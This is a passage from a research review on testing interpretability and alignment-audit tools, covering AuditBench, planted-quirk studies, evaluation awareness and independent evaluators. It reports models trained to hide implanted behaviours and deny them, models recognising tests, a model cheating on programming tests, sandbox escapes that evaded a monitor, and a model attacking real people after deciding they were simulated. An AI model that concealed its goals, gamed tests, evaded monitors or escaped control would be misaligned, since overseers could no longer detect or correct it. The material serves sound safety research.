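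The replication trained another model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have the same objective, using a somewhat different procedure. This time, having the model write as the user or in the third person revealed almost nothing after the final stage of training. A standard SAE still had a feature that activated when the model exploited several unrelated biases, such as by adding needless decimal places or recommending films. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and technology. The replication did not include a game, so nobody knows whether the feature would have led investigators to the objective.

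Human investigators cannot replay the game once they know the answer, and four teams are too few to measure a tool's value. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the people with language-model agents. A single agent solved the original game 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. The developers had used this game to improve the agents, so the success rates may be lower on other models.

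### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used agents to compare tools on a wider range of flaws. They implanted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, each in four models, for a total of 56 models. The behaviours include always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

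Two of the four versions learned the behaviour from transcripts that demonstrate it, and the other two from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The team then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate replies that don't reveal the behaviour. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also shows the model confessions as examples of what to avoid, and KTO made the models more secretive.

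The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. It could always chat with the target model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it named ten possible behaviours. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the ten to be correct. The team ran the investigator 16 times on each target model with each tool, or 896 times per tool.

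| Tools available to the investigator | Success |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat plus a basic sampling tool (three versions) | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat plus records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat plus steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |
| Chat plus scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat plus scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat plus scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

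The three sampling tools are black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. Prefilling writes the first words of the model's reply, user sampling has the model write the user's next message, and text completion has the model continue raw text outside any conversation. In the scaffolded versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs for the tool and returns all the results together.

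Scaffolded text completion had the best overall score, 58.0%, but its success varied widely by type of model. It succeeded 86.6% of the time on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO, which implies an average of only about 31% on the transcript-trained models. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may well produce similar text when it continues a passage, so this tool suits how the researchers implanted the flaw.

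White-box tools, which read or change the model's internals, depended on the training too. The table compares the average of five such tools with chat alone:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | Success rises from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | SFT | Almost none (about 34% with or without them) |
| Documents | KTO | Success falls by 3.5 points |
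| Transcripts | KTO | Success falls by 3.8 points |

The one clear gain may depend on a few behaviours. On document-trained models with SFT, the investigator identified scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAE features, and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With 14 behaviours weighted equally, this one adds 5.8 points to the activation oracle's average gain over chat alone on such models. The model with this behaviour was one of the 12 on which Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools, all of which had SFT. Two of the scaffolded black-box tools found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

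The investigator had the least success with models trained on transcripts and then with KTO. Its success rate on these models averaged 22.2% across tools. Nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Even these figures may overstate how well the investigator detected hidden behaviours, because it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Giving it an unmodified model and counting how often its ten guesses included each behaviour would show how much of its success came from guessing.

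### Why useful evidence may not help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator that could act on the results. In one test, a language model read a fixed set of outputs from a tool and named ten possible behaviours. In another, a judge who knew the hidden behaviour decided whether each output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not help the investigator. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

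The investigator often ignored a good tool or used it badly. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. In document-trained models, the scaffolded version reliably exposed behaviours that the investigator found in only about 15% of runs with the basic version. When the investigator could write the start of a reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

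Tools also distracted the investigator from methods that worked. After reading the records of automated conversations, the investigator sent the target about a third as many test messages as with chat alone, and in half of these runs it used those messages to follow up ideas from the records. Steering a model towards honesty often made it falsely report faults. On the document-trained models with SFT, the conversation records lowered success by 5 points and steering lowered it by 11.

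Even when the investigator saw good evidence, it had to think of the right explanation. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. One of its SAE features was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. A judge who knows about the cheating can see the connection at once, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

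These losses multiply. Suppose a tool produces strong evidence for 80% of models, the investigator consults it in half of its runs, and it draws the right conclusion 40% of the time. The tool leads to a correct answer in 16% of runs (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4). Some of those runs would have succeeded with chat alone, and other runs will fail because the tool distracted the investigator, so the uplift could easily be zero or negative.

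Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger investigator might use the tools better, so AuditBench does not establish a limit on how much white-box tools can contribute. It does show that a high clarity score for a tool's output cannot replace a test of whether the output helps someone find a fault. A training method that raises such a score would need the same test.

### The same behaviour, implanted in different ways

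AuditBench did not require different versions of a behaviour to be equally strong. If a document-trained model shows its flaw more often than a transcript-trained one, that alone may make it easier to audit. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) removed most of this difference in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 small models, based on OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to each have one of three harmless quirks. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters.

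The team used seven training techniques. Three fine-tune a finished model, one on transcripts, one on documents and one by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. Three more do the same but mix unrelated text into the data. The seventh, integrated DPO, adds the quirk to the data for a preference-training stage that the model would have gone through anyway. Of the seven, this is probably closest to how an unwanted behaviour would arise by accident.

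The researchers adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often on relevant prompts. Nearly all appeared at a rate within six percentage points of the integrated version's. They also checked that an investigator who saw only ordinary outputs could rarely guess the quirk, and left out one group of models that failed.

The team then applied activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The logit lens shows which words a model's mid-layer activations would favour if they went straight to the output layer, and the Jacobian lens adds a correction for what the later layers do. In most cases, the easiest version of a quirk was much easier to find than the hardest. The ranking of training techniques by how easy they made a quirk to find also changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Shuffling the training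 data made little difference in the one family where the team tried it, so the gaps do not seem to come from chance variation in training.

Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 further models by distillation. A clean model from the other family learned the quirk by imitating conversations written by one of the quirky models, its "teacher". The student models showed the quirk about as often as their teachers, but activation oracles had much more trouble finding it:

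| Models | Average success with an activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all techniques | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Distilled, all teachers | 16.3% |
| Distilled from transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Distilled from document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Distilled from DPO-trained teachers | 5.6% |

One possible explanation is that the text used for fine-tuning has an unnatural style, which leaves a trace that the tools detect. A student learns only from its teacher's normal-sounding replies, so it would pick up the quirk without the trace. If so, success on the directly trained models partly measures how well a tool detects fine-tuning.

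This is a serious problem for audit benchmarks, because they are meant to show how well a tool would find a flaw that arose by accident, but the score also depends on how researchers implanted the flaw. Researchers cannot correct for this by adjusting scores by a fixed amount, because the effect of each technique varies. For example, in eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data lowered success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four, although earlier research had suggested that it reliably made quirks harder to find. The models were small and the quirks simple, so the size of these effects may not carry over to larger models, but AuditBench's results on a 70-billion-parameter model also depended strongly on training.

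Part of the variation may come from accidental damage during fine-tuning. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of these models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Wang and colleagues then built clinical models with biases about gender, age or race, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and audited 163 of them. Among the models with the racial bias, those with more medical knowledge had more words related to the bias in their Jacobian-lens output (a correlation of 0.49). Among those with the gender bias, the models that had kept more of their conversational ability had fewer such words (−0.40). The paper stresses that these are only correlations. Their opposite signs suggest that choosing undamaged models would not make different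 benchmarks agree.

### Behaviour that nobody implanted

One can show an understanding of a hidden behaviour by naming it or by predicting what the model will do. *Pando* (2026) implants a secret decision rule in a model and scores each tool by how much it improves predictions on new cases, compared with methods that use only the model's inputs and outputs. It also controls whether the model explains its decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all, because a tool can add nothing if the model reveals its rule. Because the rule is implanted, the results may still depend on the training used to implant it.

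Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, avoid implanting anything. Their method, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers to ordinary prompts, then changes the prompts to find out what causes it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a program that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

The result of randomNum(10, 2) can be anything from 2 to 11, but Gemma answered 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The input names "max" and "min" caused this mistake. When the investigating agent renamed them "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

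Counterfactual scoring turns each experiment like this into a test question. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, sees the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimates the probability that the change would make the behaviour much more or less common. The answer is yes if the change altered the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the difference was at most 15. The changes in the "no" questions are hard to rule out because they come from explanations that the investigating agent thought worth testing. Unlike a rating of an explanation, each question has a right answer, which the researchers obtained by running the model.

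Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an SAE or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either of the models tested. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, AUC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004 in every setting they tried, and the change was always consistent with zero. Results were similar with predictors from two other companies and in a long automated search for better ways to use the tools.

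The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the link between them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the questions whose answer was yes. Similar tools have helped in auditing games, perhaps because an implanted secret often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, which an investigator can spot without knowing what it does. Here, the predictor could already see the names "max" and "min" and needed to know whether they affected the behaviour.

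The test leaves out some situations in which tools might help. Predictors only have to judge a hypothesis they are given, whereas an auditor may need a tool to help form one. Predictors also cannot steer the model or patch its activations, because this would come close to running the experiment. All the questions concern causes that can be found by changing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run the model could answer the questions directly, but they regard the test as a stand-in for harder cases in which nobody can check the answer.

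One hidden behaviour is recognising a test without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer when it recognises a test, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. They then checked whether ten probes, 22 measures based on the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles could predict the symbol. None predicted it reliably.

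The symbol is an imperfect label, though. The trained model used it on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 0.2% of runs on scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, even though the original model openly suspected a test in 13.5% of its runs on those scenarios. The symbol may therefore indicate exam-like questions better than it indicates suspicion. If so, a tool that detects suspicion could still get a low score.

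### Testing a training method with an audit

Most of these studies compare tools on the same models. To support a claim that a training method makes models easier to audit, researchers need to reverse the design, giving the same investigators the same tools and time on a model trained with the method and on its matched baseline. If S is the success rate, A the new model and B the baseline, then

effect of a tool on a given model = S(with tool) − S(without tool)

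effect of the training method = S(A) − S(B), with the same tools for both

Researchers should measure the second difference both with and without access to the models' internals, as in this invented example:

| Model | Chat alone | Chat and internal tools | Uplift from the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, new training method | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| B, baseline | 30% | 40% | 10 points |

Model A is easier to audit, but the tools raise the success rate by the same 10 points with both models, so A's internals have not become more useful. The method may have made A's responses longer or more likely to reveal hidden behaviours. If the success rate with A rose from 50% without the tools to 80% with them, the uplift would be 30 points, which would support the claim about A's internals.

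No published study seems to have made this comparison for sparse weights, concept bottlenecks, harmonic loss or any other method intended to make models more readable, although a fuller search might find one. *The Model Organism Lottery* comes closest, because it applies the same tools to models that differ in training. But its seven training techniques are for implanting a quirk, not for making models more readable. The study shows that such an experiment is practical and that training can greatly change what tools find. It also shows that the result could easily mislead, because a small difference in how researchers implant the flaw in A and B could outweigh the effect of the method being tested.

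Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a change to the prompt would change their own behaviour. The trained models did this much better than the untrained versions, even on new kinds of prompt. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. The training had taught facts about how the first model behaves, and there was no sign that this model was drawing on its own internal state to make its predictions.

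Another difficulty is that implanting a flaw in a readable model may destroy what the training method achieved. AuditBench's models, for instance, learned their behaviours through adapters, which add a correction to whole weight matrices. Merging such an adapter into a model with sparse weights would normally make most of the zero weights nonzero. The researchers would have to keep the weights sparse while implanting the behaviour, then check that it is equally strong in both models. In a concept bottleneck, they would also need to choose flaws that the designers had not anticipated when listing the concepts, since a flaw with its own labelled concept would be unusually easy to find.

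Counterfactual scoring would avoid the implant. Researchers could run CHIVE on both models, collect the odd behaviours each already has, and measure how much access to that model's internals improves a predictor's answers. The two models would have different oddities, some easier to predict than others, so the fair comparison is between these improvements rather than the raw scores. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $3,300 on each run of the pipeline for their evaluation data, excluding the cost of running the target model. Training the matched baseline would probably cost far more.

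## Standards for evidence used in safety audits

A research paper can make a narrow claim on narrow evidence. If it shows that a probe works for one property of one small model, little harm is done if the result doesn't hold for other properties or models. A safety auditor may advise on whether a company should release a model, and may rely on an interpretability tool to conclude that a danger is absent. A wrong conclusion then does much more harm, so the evidence for the tool has to be better.

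### What an auditor needs

An auditor does not know in advance what is wrong with the model. If auditors could list every dangerous behaviour, they could test for each one. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, treated this incomplete knowledge as the main reason to want interpretability, because people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a system.

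Missed flaws are harmful, and even a large improvement in detection leaves many of them undetected. Suppose 10% of the models that reach an auditor have a serious hidden flaw, and the audit finds 35% of these flaws and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes still has a 6.7% chance of being flawed (0.065/0.965). Raising the detection rate to 50% lowers this to 5.3%, and raising it to 90% lowers it to 1.1%. A training method could therefore make audits more successful but barely strengthen the case for releasing a model that passes.

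An auditor also needs less trust in a tool when it finds a flaw than when it finds nothing. If a tool of doubtful reliability suggests that a model sabotages code, the auditor can check by giving the model coding tasks. Once the auditor has confirmed the sabotage, the tool's weaknesses no longer matter. When the tool finds nothing, the auditor has no such check and must rely on the tool's record.

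The model may also recognise that it is being audited. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the findings. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than the team had expected.

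*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The article also reports escape tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, 45% of its escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. In 96% of runs of another test, the same model considered whether it was being evaluated.

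OpenAI expects the trend to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining improves a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, while reinforcement learning can improve its control over what it writes. If written reasoning reveals less, auditors have more reason to examine the model's internals.

A model's stated belief that it is in a test does not settle how to interpret its behaviour. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would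 harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Anthropic already uses interpretability tools to study evaluation awareness. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator read the model's internal states during each test conversation, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the conversations met that standard, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A judge's reading of internal states cannot supply that estimate, but researchers could get one by rerunning the same scenarios with the representation of being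 tested suppressed, and again with random directions suppressed as a control.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor also needs access, which developers began to widen in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR has six evaluators at the company and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

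Anthropic can still remove confidential material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks later. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

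In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Only Goodfire's assignment centres on interpretability. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire analyses model internals to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will examine, among other things, whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its controls.

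OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors are narrower than Anthropic's. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks, and OpenAI decides on requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which requests OpenAI declined. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), NPR reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups.

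The terms of a safety audit affect what evidence about a training method an outsider can collect. An evaluator with a finished model can run an interpretability tool on it but cannot compare it with a baseline unless the developer trains one. Redactions may then prevent readers from checking the comparison. Evaluators could reduce this problem by publishing their plan before they start, so that readers can at least check whether the reported conclusion answers the original question.

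### Published proposals for standards

Proposed standards for interpretability differ mainly in what they count as success. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use. Application-grounded evaluations have experts do the real task with the method's help, human-grounded evaluations give people a simpler task, and functionally grounded evaluations replace people with a formal score, such as sparsity. They considered formal scores most appropriate for types of model that experiments with people had already validated. Most of the evidence for training methods consists of formal scores, and for many of these methods nobody has done those experiments.

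In *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) focused less on users than on whether a claim could be proven wrong. According to Lee and colleagues, they argued that heatmaps and pictures of what a component responds to may build intuition without committing the researcher to a claim that an experiment could refute.

Lee and colleagues match each of their three standards to a different use. To repair a known fault, researchers need a falsifiable claim about its cause. To detect bad reasoning behind acceptable answers, they need a method that finds the same mechanism each time. To anticipate faults nobody has seen, they need a method that predicts. An auditor looking for unknown problems depends most on prediction, but none of the four families of methods in their table received a clear "Yes" for it.

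Causal checklists help researchers check whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating, the changes they made to the model, and the explanations they cannot tell apart with their evidence. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. An auditor faces a similar problem in telling an honest model from one that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two if the model can recognise every experiment as a test.

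Mahale starts from the idea that an audit is worth commissioning only if two auditors would reach the same conclusion. He calls a claim "filable" if the most common conclusion accounts for a large enough share of all defensible analyses:

largest share ≥ 1 − α

where α is the disagreement that a regulator will tolerate. The analyst must list the defensible choices in advance, cite a source for each, and use fixed code to turn each circuit into a statement. At the loosest tolerance he considered, the share has to reach 80%. In his experiment on GPT-2 it was 41%.

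Conclusions can agree and still be wrong. In the same experiment, random circuits with 1,000 or more edges touched every component of the model, so the code turned all of them into the same statement. These circuits would pass the test with 100% agreement, even though they contain no information about the model. The rule therefore needs a random control.

The November 2026 review by Barez and colleagues proposes a common framework with five dimensions for evaluating claims, and separately discusses which methods suit which safety uses. It lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks, and treats mechanistic interpretability as one methodology among many.

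A method can meet one of these standards and fail another. A tool that has a model continue raw text may help investigators find flaws, and so do well in an application-grounded test, without supporting any claim about a mechanism. The circuit for closing a string in a sparse model supports precise claims that an experiment could refute, but nobody has shown that it helps with an audit. Evidence may fully support a claim as narrow as "refusal is decodable at layer 12" without helping anyone decide whether to release a model.

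### A graded set of standards

Since each proposal guards against a different mistake, an auditor needs requirements from several of them, but an exploratory paper does not need them all. The following eight standards are in rough order of cost:

| Standard | Failure it prevents | First needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of equal capability | A model looks clearer because it represents less | Exploratory research |
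| Untrained-network control | The architecture or the tool produces the score without any learning | Exploratory research |
| Several seeds | One lucky training run passes for an effect of the method | Exploratory research |
| Claim fixed in advance | Researchers pick the tool, layer or prompts that favour their model | A claim that the method works |
| Blind prediction of new behaviour | A convincing explanation is wrong about the model | A claim that the method works |
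| Black-box rival | Internals get the credit for what a conversation would have revealed | A claim that the method works |
| Hidden behaviours unknown to the designers | The method works only on the flaws it was built for | A deployment decision |
| Survival of further training | The model stops being readable before or after release | A deployment decision |

The first three standards are enough for exploratory research if the paper describes its result as exploratory. A deployment decision that relies on a clean result needs all eight.

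Models compared for interpretability should be equally capable in the subject of the audit as well as overall. Two models can have the same average loss even if one is much worse at chemistry, and that model may have fewer and tidier chemistry features for the same reason. If the training method reduces capability, the team needs two baselines. Comparing the new model with a baseline trained with the same compute shows how much capability the method loses, and comparing it with a smaller baseline of equal capability shows whether the new model is more interpretable only because it is less capable.

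The untrained control matters because networks with random weights have matched trained ones on automated interpretability scores. It adds no training runs, so there is little reason to omit it. Three seeds are too few to measure the variation between training runs precisely, but they can reveal a result that appears in only one run.

To fix a claim in advance, a team has to write down the two models, the tool, the prompts, the score and the smallest difference that would count as support for the claim. Mahale went further and drafted an abstract for each possible result before running the main experiment, so that he could not later present the actual result as a surprise. He also kept a dated record of every departure from the plan.

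In a blind prediction, one person studies the explanation and writes down what the model will do on new inputs, and another runs the model. The inputs must be ones on which competing explanations predict different behavior. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation system that has to choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor". If all the doctors in the researchers' examples are men and all the men are doctors, a neuron that responds to them could represent either the profession or the gender. It would suggest that the system is biased only if it represents the profession. A sentence about a male nurse would distinguish the two possibilities. Blind predictions can also expose a circuit that is an artifact of pruning, or a concept score that carries leaked information.

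The black-box baseline should be the strongest available and get the same time and money as the method, including a share of the cost of training the new model. In AuditBench, the best black-box tool did far better than chat alone, so beating chat alone would not have shown that access to the model's internals was needed.

People outside the design team should choose the hidden behaviours after the method is finished. Some of these behaviours should not appear on the investigators' prompts, because a model that can detect tests may behave well throughout the audit. The trial should also include models with no planted flaw, to measure false alarms.

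Audits should cover the effects of further training because developers keep changing a model after pretraining, and often after release. One of Steerling-8B's four interpretability scores became nearly twice as bad during instruction training. A team can test for this by giving the new model and its baseline the same further training and then repeating the audit. If developers plan to use the reading tool's output as a training signal, they need a harder test, which is to train both models on that signal and then check with a different tool whether the unwanted behaviour has gone or only become harder to see.

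### How large a trial would have to be

Suppose investigators find the hidden behaviour in 35% of runs on the baseline and a team hopes that its training method will raise this to 50%. If every run is independent, the number of runs needed for each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With p₁ = 0.35 and p₂ = 0.50, the result is 7.84 × 0.4775/0.0225, or about 166. A slightly more exact formula gives 170.

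Runs on the same behaviour are not independent, because some behaviours are easy to find and others are hard. If the correlation between runs on one behaviour is ρ and there are m runs for each, the team has to multiply the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.3 and 16 runs per behaviour, this factor is 5.5, so the trial needs 935 runs, or 59 behaviours:

| Runs per behaviour | Factor | Behaviours needed | Runs on each model |
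|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 170 | 170 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 81 | 324 |
| 16 | 5.5 | 59 | 944 |
| 64 | 19.9 | 53 | 3,392 |

Extra runs on the same behaviours soon stop helping, so the team needs at least 51 behaviours (170 × 0.3) however many runs it does. AuditBench has 14 behaviours. With 16 runs each, they would be worth about 41 independent runs, enough to detect a rise of roughly 30 points but not one of 15.

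Pairing reduces the number. If the team implants the same behaviours in both models, it can compare success on each behaviour separately, so differences in difficulty partly cancel. Let r be the correlation between a behaviour's difficulty in one model and in the other. The number of behaviours is then

170 × [ρ(1 − r) + (1 − ρ)/m]

With 16 runs per behaviour, the formula gives 33 behaviours if r = 0.5 and 18 if r = 0.8. These are minimums, because the formula slightly underestimates the number needed when that number is small. Pairing can't correct for implants that differ in strength.

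The calculation so far treats the two models as fixed, but the claim is about a training method. Suppose audit success varies between training runs of the same method with a standard deviation of 5 points. With one model per method, this variation alone gives the comparison a margin of error of about 14 points (1.96 × √2 × 5), nearly as large as the effect. With five models per method, the margin falls to about 6 points. The team could spread the behaviours over the five models instead of repeating the whole trial on each.

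To attribute a rise in audit success to clearer internals, the team must also compare how much internal tools raise the success rate in each of the two models. This requires four groups of runs instead of two, because each model is audited with and without the tools. Detecting a 15-point difference between those increases takes about twice as many runs per group as detecting a 15-point difference in success rates, or about four times as many in total.

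Even a successful trial would show only that the new model is easier to audit than the baseline. For a release decision, the auditor also needs an upper limit on the share of flaws that the audit misses. To be 95% confident that the audit misses fewer than 5% of flaws, the auditor would have to find 59 out of 59 independent flaws, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Lowering the limit to 1% would require finding 299 out of 299. An audit that succeeds half the time falls far short of both standards.

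### Cost and realism

The exploratory standards are practical for early work on small models. A team that would have trained one new model and one baseline trains three of each, and also runs its tools on untrained copies. The large trial is necessary only when somebody wants to rely on the method. Its number of runs is not unusual, since AuditBench used 896 per tool. Devising several dozen behaviours and training matched models takes more resources than the runs do.

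A better version of the objection is that new ideas often do worse than established ones at first, so requiring them to outperform established ones would end promising work early. Exploratory papers should therefore have to report the baseline and the controls, but not beat them. Readers can then see that a method is still behind, and the researchers can argue that it will improve.

A more serious problem is that planted behaviours may be unrealistic. *The Model Organism Lottery* showed that the way researchers implant a flaw can change which tools find it, so a trial could favour a training method for reasons unrelated to natural flaws. The team can implant each behaviour in several ways and check that the method's advantage does not depend on one of them, but this covers only the ways people have thought of.

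Audits could also be checked against real incidents, in which the fault was not planted. One example is Mythos 5's attack on real people, and AISI has recreated the conditions in which it occurs. Developers could keep early versions of their models and, if they later discover a fault in one, give its early versions to auditors who have not heard about the fault. The supply of such incidents is limited, because once one becomes public, human auditors know what the fault is and AI investigators may learn it in training.

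When a training method is tested on models with planted flaws, failure is probably more informative than success, because planted flaws often leave conspicuous traces. A method that doesn't make these flaws easier to find is unlikely to help with natural ones. If it succeeds, it still needs to be shown to work on natural flaws.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Some researchers would disagree that interpretability must be useful in an audit to be worthwhile, because understanding may be valuable long before anyone can use it. This is part of a wider dispute about how the field should measure progress.

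In December 2025, Neel Nanda announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had "pivoted to a new approach: pragmatic interpretability". In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues argued that progress on reverse-engineering whole networks had been disappointing, and that researchers can easily mislead themselves without an outside check. They proposed choosing a concrete safety problem, finding a measurable proxy task for it, and trying the simplest method first, even if that is only a prompt. One of their examples was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested and then checked whether it behaved worse. They also allowed open-ended exploration, with a time limit and a practical test at the end.

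Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's paper on sparse circuits, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compared studying a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a partial and sometimes misleading picture. A proper debugger, by contrast, can reveal mistaken assumptions that the programmer did not know they had made. He also argued that future systems will differ from present ones, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. In his view, the ambitious programme can measure its progress by whether circuits become simpler while remaining faithful.

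*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post by yogesh, criticises the pragmatic approach for mixing two standards, one for understanding and one for results. Researchers who study a model's internals do extra work, but then compete on results with black-box methods that don't require it. Their work continues if it improves the measured result, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. yogesh gives the example of the natural-language autoencoder. Its developers at Anthropic acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced an explanation, and that the text may describe things the activation does not contain. yogesh concludes that the method may fail as both an explanation and a safety tool.

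This warning about how laboratories choose projects is reasonable, but it is a weaker objection to testing a tool before an auditor relies on it. If a black-box method is cheaper and finds more flaws, the auditor should use it, however much the other tool teaches researchers. The warning is a good reason not to require exploratory work to outperform a black-box method, so that standard applies only once a team claims that its method works.

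The ambitious view is most persuasive for models that recognise tests. A proxy task is itself a test, so a method could succeed on it but fail when the model treats the situation as real. Joshi and colleagues propose using causal analysis to state when success on a proxy should carry over to other conditions, and argue that this complements the pragmatic approach. An account of the mechanism could do the same if it identified what makes the model treat a situation as a test and what the model does differently as a result. Such an account need not be immediately useful to count as progress, but researchers who propose one can still commit to predictions, such as which details of a scenario would change the model's behaviour, and have someone else change those details and run the model.
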